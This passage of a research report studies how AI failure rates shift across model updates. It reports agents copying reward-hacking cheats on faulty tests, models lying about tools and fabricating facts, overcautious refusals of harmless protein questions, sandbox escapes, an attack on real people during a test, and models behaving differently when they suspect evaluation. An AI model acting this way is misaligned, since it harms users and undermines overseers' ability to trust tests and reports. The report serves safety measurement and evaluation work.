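If answering in German were a serious failure and the name came up in one conversation in 10,000, the overall failure rate would have risen from zero to about one in 14,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have a 93 percent chance of showing no change. A developer who had tried each set of data separately would have seen nothing wrong, because the effects of two updates don't simply add up. The developer has to measure the failure rate on the final model, with inputs that include whatever triggers the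 behavior, and may not know what that is.

### Filters that read the model's internal state

Some safety filters are small classifiers that take an embedding as input, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a piece of text. If an update to the model changes these numbers, a classifier trained on the old ones may misclassify text.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such a classifier to recognize toxic comments, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The score fell from 85 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 percent, and 72 percent of its errors had a confidence above 80 percent. Someone monitoring only confidence could easily have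 missed the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues added much more noise than they suggest. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, which moves an embedding of length 1 by about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree they describe.

They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because the change should shift every comment's score by almost the same amount and leave the ranking nearly unchanged, and ROC-AUC measures only the ranking. They acknowledge that real updates may shift embeddings differently, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question. Their test is a reason to check a filter after each update, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates break filters.

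Studies of real fine-tuning are more encouraging on this point. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's internal states still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, although the model had become more willing to comply with both. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that a simple classifier can still recognize harmful requests that the model no longer refuses. A developer can therefore probably build a working filter for the new model, but these results don't guarantee that the old filter still works with its old settings.

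A weaker filter can greatly shorten a return period even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 and a filter stops 99 percent of them, so users see one per million requests. If the filter then stops only half, users see one per 20,000 requests, 50 times as many. A developer who relies on that filter to count failures will miss every harmful answer that reaches users.

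### Agents that copy one another

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to see whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task that couldn't be done. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

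Agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the record to rule out other differences between teams. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view.

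The 44 percent for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than its 7 percent when working alone, even though the record contained no cheats. Vaid traced the difference to one line in which only teams were told that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. With that line, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not get the line.

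Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated.

In the largest experiment, Vaid linked 256 agents in a network, let each see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Across 12 such networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

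Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. The planted cheater had six neighbors, or 3 percent of the 191 agents under test in each network, so most of the 11 percent who cheated in the first round had not seen its work. Vaid found another possible cause in a separate experiment, in which seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. Neighbors in a network share such circumstances, so the gap between 44 and 2 percent may overstate the effect of copying. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying's effect. The task also matters a great deal, because on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

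Even so, copying on anything like this scale would violate the assumption of independent failures used to calculate a return period. Suppose an agent working alone fails once in a million tasks, and a developer puts seven agents on each task. If their failures were independent, two or more would fail on the same task about twice in 100 billion tasks. Now suppose each of the other six agents copies the first failure with probability 0.44. The first failure still occurs in about 7 tasks per million, but at least one other agent copies it 97 percent of the time. Two or more agents therefore fail in about 6.8 tasks per million, more than 300,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. A developer relying on the other agents to catch the first one's mistake would have a far less reliable system than expected.

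Copies can lead to further copies. If each failure causes R more on average, the expected size of a cluster is

1 + R + R² + ··· = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. For an agent with six neighbors that each copy a failure 15 percent of the time, R is 0.9 and a cluster contains 10 failures on average. If they copy it 16.5 percent of the time, R is 0.99 and the average is 100. Above 16.7 percent, R is more than 1, and a cluster can keep growing until it runs out of agents. Real clusters would be smaller than this, because agents share neighbors and can only copy a failure once. But an update that made agents slightly more inclined to copy could still cause many more failures, and tests of single agents would show no change at all.

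Agents can also carry copied behavior from one task to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, and 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Successive tasks in one conversation are therefore not independent trials, but starting a new conversation removes most of the dependence.

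Agents may be less likely to copy a rare failure, such as making a harmful remark or deleting a file, than to copy a cheat. The cheat in these experiments solved a problem that every agent had, and those failures do not.

### From common failures to rare ones

None of these studies estimated the rate of a rare failure before and after an ordinary update. Most measured failures that occurred in at least several percent of trials, usually in small models and often after changes that the researchers had chosen to produce a large effect. Angell and colleagues estimated very low probabilities, but they changed the wording and not the model.

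Predicting how the rate of a rare failure will change from a change in a common one requires an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of harmful answers to a typical harmful request from 2 to 30 percent. That increase alone doesn't determine the new rate for a request that used to get a harmful answer once in a million times.

The training may multiply the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor for every request. The odds for the typical request rose 21-fold, so the rare failure would now occur 21 times in a million. Alternatively, each answer may have a normally distributed severity score, and the training may raise all the scores by the same amount. Going from 2 to 30 percent takes an increase of 1.53 standard deviations, which would raise the rare failure to about 630 in a million. Both assumptions fit the common failure exactly, but their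 predictions for the rare one differ by a factor of 30.

Some evidence supports a shift that affects all requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* concludes that different types of harm share one mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues found a general rise in compliance. But in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the rate changed only under particular prompts, which neither assumption would have predicted.

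Measuring the rare failure directly would be better, and it is feasible. A tester needs about 24 million answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from one to two failures in a million, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 1,000 answers a second, generating them takes less than seven hours per version. About 100,000 answers from each version would be enough to detect a hundredfold rise. Grading the answers is harder than generating them. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have to read about 2,400 false alarms per version to find the real failures, about 24 in the old version and 48 in the new one.

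## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer can measure how often a new model fails a test, but would rather know how often it will fail with real users. In 2026 OpenAI published a study in which Williams and colleagues forecast how often three successive ChatGPT models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with the rates in use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

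Their method, deployment simulation, starts with people's past conversations with the current model. The researchers pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a rental contract, GPT-5.4 might receive the first two questions, GPT-5.2's answers to them and the third question, and would answer only the third.

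An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list. For each kind on the final list, the researchers write instructions for a grader (GPT-5 Thinking) and freeze them. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real replies to measure the actual rate.

If x is a conversation up to the user's latest message, the forecast is

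Σ D_old(x) · e_new(x)

and the rate in use is

Σ D_new(x) · e_new(x)

The developer measures the new model's behavior directly, so they don't have to guess how retraining changes a rare failure. They only have to assume that people will keep having the same kinds of conversation.

Freezing the grader keeps changes in grading from being mistaken for changes in the model, but it can also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000, it adds 10 to both the forecast and the actual rate, so a forecast of 1 and an actual rate of 10 would appear as 11 and 20. The grader can't have wrongly flagged replies that often in the rarest categories, where it flagged only one or two per 100,000, but it may have in others.

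Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow or that could harm a vulnerable user, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouragement to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.

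The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat. A company that builds its own product on the same model could see quite different rates.

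Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on these prompts to their rates in use, both on logarithmic scales, and used GPT-5.4's score to forecast its rate. Challenging Prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

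### How close the forecasts came

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation after release, and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the new forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a misbehavior occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

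The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others under every model, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. The correlation with GPT-5.4's outcomes, calculated from the published rates, was 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error was about 1.5 for both.

The forecasts did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction by comparing replays of the old and new models. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right 84 percent of the time. Challenging Prompts also covered 13 of these cases, and it got the direction right in 7 of them, compared with 12 for the replays.

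Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. The extremism prompts were hard enough to draw unsafe answers from earlier models, but none of these models gave one. With no failures to compare, the test couldn't rank the models, so it showed no change while the rate in use rose, fell and rose again by factors of between 2.5 and 18.

Thirteen cases from three releases is a small sample, and rates for different categories tended to rise or fall together at each release. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the replays were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

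### The old rate is hard to beat

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would, on average, be more accurate than the old rates. They were not. For each category, the researchers scored a forecast p against the K flagged replies they found among N:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored lower than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher. The forecasts registered before release had also failed to beat the old rates.

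This result depends on very few categories, because the score gives the most weight to common misbehavior. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 hurt the score more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The simulation would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if the excluded category were lying about tools, which it forecast very well. At one stage the simulation appeared to be ahead, only because someone had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, although the correction made their own method's result worse.

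The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. This grouping favors the simulation in the first group, where the old rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

Before release, a developer can see where the forecast differs from the old rate. The table shows the six categories where GPT-5.4's forecast differed most, in flagged replies per 100,000.

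| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were very good. The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer relying on the old rate would have missed. The fourth forecast correctly predicted a fall but overstated it. The last two predicted large falls in kinds of misbehavior that became more common. So half of the simulation's predictions of a big change were roughly right, and nothing in the forecasts distinguished these from the rest.

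The forecast for calculator hacking was the furthest off, at one case in 59,000 replies when the actual rate was one in 2,800. The forecast rate corresponds to only three or four cases in the roughly 200,000 old conversations available to replay, but chance can't explain the error, since the actual rate would have produced about 70.

Across all 20 categories, five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

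### Errors from the simulation and errors from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own users' conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its misbehavior rate when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate when replaying its own, and r(5.4) for its actual rate. Then

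r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The ratio on the left is the full error. The first bracket measures the effect of changed traffic, since only the conversations differ. The second measures the faults of the simulation, since only the surroundings differ. If one bracket is above 1 and the other below, the errors partly cancel.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, changes in traffic would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 in any category. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the replayed answers with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

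GPT-5.2's conversations came from December and January and GPT-5.4's from late March. The change in what people asked between those periods did not alter any category's rate by more than a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging, but these were users of the same product, talking to two fairly similar models. The input distribution D could change far more in a week if a hospital adopted the model.

A developer can look for faults in the simulation before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. When GPT-5.2 did this, it produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, compared with its actual rate of 56.0. This test had already shown that the simulation produced too little harassment, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 compared with an actual rate of 63.4.

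The obvious correction is to use the replays only to estimate the relative change, then multiply the old actual rate by it. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54, which is much closer. But across the 27 published comparisons of disallowed content, the typical error is a factor of about 1.65 with or without the correction, compared with about 1.8 for assuming no change. The correction helps with common misbehavior but does badly with the rarest, because the ratio of two tiny counts is mostly noise. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, the corrected forecast for extremism would have been too low by a factor of about 10, while the uncorrected one was too low by a factor of only 1.5.

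### Drift during the life of one model

The old model's rate is a good forecast only if it is stable while that model is in use. For the median category, weekly rates varied more within a deployment than the rate changed from one deployment to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the most variable quarter of categories.

A developer who measures a rate only once, at release, could therefore be wrong about a typical category before any new model appears. For the categories that change most, which are also the ones a developer most needs to forecast, a new release is the bigger source of error.

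System prompt updates and chance may each explain some of the variation within a deployment. If something occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a weekly sample of 50,000 would contain about five cases, but it could easily contain two or nine.

Williams and colleagues drew their old conversations from each entire deployment, partly to even out seasonal effects. They now think using only the most recent weeks might have been better. Hydrologists reached a similar compromise with the updated stationary model, which assumes that conditions stay as they were at the end of the record.

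### Models that recognize a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces a problem that affects most other tests, which is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Second, a monitor read the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded. Williams and colleagues give these figures:

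| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows only that the tests are recognizable, often from something as simple as an exam-style question. The second and third columns are more worrying because they show that the model was reasoning about the test as it worked. The simulation's rates are slightly lower than those in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and that these are less common in the simulation.

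Newer models more often consider whether they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, cites the report's finding that in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

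A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. But if the model did behave differently in the runs where it considered this, we would learn little from a test about its behavior in use. Only 40 of 1,000 clean runs would be ones in which the model had not considered a test, and 40 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 7 percent.

Test recognition can make the measured rate too low or too high. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding an opening line to the prompt that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.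 If it is typical, though, a correction for test recognition that worked for one version would be wrong by a factor of about five for the next.

During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may do more harm in a test than in use. But they also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

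Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks where an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and an incorrect one. So knowing how often a model recognizes tests isn't enough to correct a failure rate measured in them, because the error also depends on the purpose the model infers for the test.

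Developers don't always publish the information needed for a correction. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

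Replaying real conversations avoids most of these problems for now, but the grading still depends on the model's written reasoning. The grader counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was false. If a new model writes less of its reasoning, its measured rate of fabrication will fall even if it misleads people just as often. Freezing the grader's instructions doesn't prevent this. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become significantly harder to monitor.

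### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI describes doing this with five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

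For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old, and it suggests that a large part of a chatbot's misbehavior rate comes from the model rather than from recent changes in what people ask. But 64 percent is too low to rely on for a single comparison.

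Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A bigger uncertainty is whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT's models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

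### Agents that use tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times during one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. The developer can't rebuild all of this, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4. The simulating model had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. They then showed a judge a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model lacked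 the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time when it had it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, like the model that simulated the responses, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation against it. Two endings can also look equally realistic but lead to different rates of rare failure. A better check compared GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in the simulation with its actual rates, and they roughly matched, just about within the margin of error. Williams and colleagues also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories, but they don't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behavior.

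### Failures too rare to appear

All of these results concern misbehavior that is fairly common compared with the events return periods usually describe. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about one in 300 replies to one in 45,000. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur about 5,000 times a day.

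The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a higher detection limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect anything that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. With up to ten new kinds, each had to occur in at least one in 35,000 conversations for them to be 95 percent confident of catching them all. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic. In retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But calculator hacking was common, and this one success is little evidence that the audit would detect a subtler failure.

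A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss failures as rare as one in 10 million. To find them, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, which means replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. OpenAI has since announced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth testing. To estimate a failure rate from these conversations, a developer would also need to know LASER's chance of picking each one.

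For example, suppose a developer has 50 million old conversations and can replay only a million. A classifier marks 1 percent of them as risky, and these contain 90 percent of the occurrences of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations overall. If the developer replays a million conversations at random, the expected number of failures is 0.1. If the developer replays all 500,000 risky conversations and 500,000 of the others, the expected number is 4.5, which is enough for a rough estimate.

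But the developer doesn't know that the classifier catches 90 percent of the failures. The 500,000 replays of unmarked conversations will almost certainly contain no failures, and from this the developer can conclude only, by the rule of three, that the failure rate in unmarked conversations is below 6 in a million. Those conversations make up 99 percent of traffic, so the developer can't rule out a total rate about 60 times the true one. Weighted sampling gives a much better estimate of the failures that the classifier can recognize, but it hardly improves the upper bound on the rest.

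New tools and abilities are a harder problem. If a new model can send email and the old one couldn't, no old conversation contains a request to send one, and reweighting the old conversations won't create any. People also start asking for more as they learn what a model can do. Williams and colleagues warn that weighted sampling would not be enough for severe failures that arise in this way, and that their results should not be taken as evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in a model's abilities. For those failures they recommend red teaming and other targeted tests, although these seldom give a rate.

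## How failure rates differ between versions, and whether users get the tested one

OpenAI checked its forecasts on three releases of one product, which is too few to tell how much a failure rate usually changes when a developer replaces a model. Other researchers have run a fixed test on dozens of successive versions, which gives a better idea of the usual change, but only for common failures. These results matter to users only if the tested version is the one that answers their requests, and outsiders usually can't check that.

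### One test, 44 versions

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same small programming tasks to 44 model versions released between March 2025 and October 2026. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, but the fifth test contradicted the specification, so no program that met the specification could pass all five. For example, one task asked for a function that recognizes palindromes, but the fifth test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test or if it changed the test file. Each version attempted 20 tasks under three conditions: no pressure, a message that its earlier attempts had failed, and a threat of shutdown.

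Agents cheated in 64 percent of the 2,640 attempts. The model version explained 44 percent of the variation between attempts, while the task and the pressure together explained 5 percent.

A version's family was a weaker predictor, explaining 31 percent of the variation in cheating rates. All six versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi cheated in 78 to 95 percent of attempts, so each version's rate predicted the next one's well. In other families the rate jumped from one version to the next, and the table lists every change of at least 30 percentage points.

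| Earlier version | Cheating rate | Next version | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 32% | DeepSeek R1 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80% | Claude Opus 5 | 2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% | Qwen3.8 Max | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | GPT-6 Sol | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% |

Some of these pairs differ in size or design as well as age, so not every row is an ordinary upgrade.

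Ozer and colleagues did a small version of the test that Luke and colleagues ran on flood records. They compared three ways of guessing the cheating rate for the 38 versions with a predecessor in the sample. The average of all versions was off by 28 points, the family average by 24 and the predecessor's rate by 18. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

Assuming that the change between the last two versions will repeat does no better. For the 32 versions with two predecessors, this method misses the published rate by an average of 19 points, compared with 17 for reusing the latest rate. A fresh test is more accurate than either method, since with 60 attempts, chance alone causes an average error of at most about 5 points. Ozer and colleagues tested 37 versions in November 2026 at a cost of about $3.30 each.

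The changes were also uneven. In half of the 38 pairs the rate moved by less than 13 points, while the seven changes in the table account for more than half of all the movement. A developer who assumes that a new version has about the same rate as the old one will usually be close, but will occasionally be far off.

Later versions cheated less overall, but the fall was sudden. The average rate was 73 percent for versions released in the first half of 2025, 77 percent for the second half, 74 percent for the first half of 2026, and 45 percent from July 2026. Among versions released before July 2026, newer ones cheated more than older ones from the same family. Ozer and colleagues picked July 2026 as the turning point after seeing the data, and they don't know what caused the fall. Developers may have trained their models against cheating, or the newer models may have recognized the test. In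 Anthropic's audits, according to cheema, awareness of a test shaped a choice in 32 percent of transcripts for Claude Opus 5.

### Changes that an overall rate hides

An update that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged is weak evidence that the next one will too. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked three successive versions of Claude Opus 141 questions about protein design, five times each. The questions came in groups of three that differed mainly in the protein involved, which was harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. A question counted as refused if the model refused it in most of the five attempts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same questions. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which concerned harmless proteins.

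For a biologist, refusing a harmless question is a failure, and the rate of such refusals rose from 33 to 77 percent. All three versions refused every dangerous question, so a tester who used only those questions would have seen no change.

The change may not have been in the model. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent gave the same type of reason, and Weidener and colleagues think this uniformity is more consistent with a filter than with case-by-case reasoning. They therefore attribute the refusals to the whole service that a customer uses, including any filters. A developer can replace a filter without releasing a new model.

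A newer model can also be better overall but make particular errors more often. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 short programs, then ran each against an ordinary test and an attack. In every family, the newest models wrote more programs that both worked and withstood the attack than the oldest did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs often let numbers overflow, an error that was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Programs by the newest OpenAI models sometimes read past the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o's had not done in these tests.

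One of these regressions has a clear cause. Several older models wrote code that searched a text for a plain string of characters. Their successors' code treated the string as a pattern with special rules, which is more flexible but lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes enormous computing time to match.

The same study shows how a failure rate depends on inputs. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 percent in Python, whose library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm. A company that moved this work from Python to Go would see about 18 times as many insecure programs with the same model.

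The failure rate for sandbox escapes depends heavily on what counts as a failure. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

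Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, writes that Anthropic also reports Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. The effect on users depends on whether "escape" means any reach outside the sandbox or only misuse of what is there. Small improvements also take many trials to confirm. If a new version's rate were 3 percent instead of 4, a tester would need about 5,300 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Changes outside the model can matter just as much. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 percent with measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model.

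All of these failures are far from rare, and the tests were built to provoke them. Three recent Claude versions never cheated in 60 attempts, but by the rule of three, each could still have a cheating rate as high as about 5 percent. The results don't show whether one version fails once in a hundred attempts and the next once in a million. They do show that large changes in rate between versions are normal for common failures, so a developer who assumes that the rates of rare failures stay the same needs a reason to think rare failures differ from common ones.

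### Can users tell which version they get?

A customer usually reaches a model through a name such as "gpt-5", which can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system a company provides. It defines a silent update as a change in a system's behavior that the provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and a date. The paper covers nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

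| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A list of the snapshot that each general name points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that a response comes from the evaluated snapshot | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't state which snapshot the results describe. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version by naming the final snapshot it tested, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in use for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

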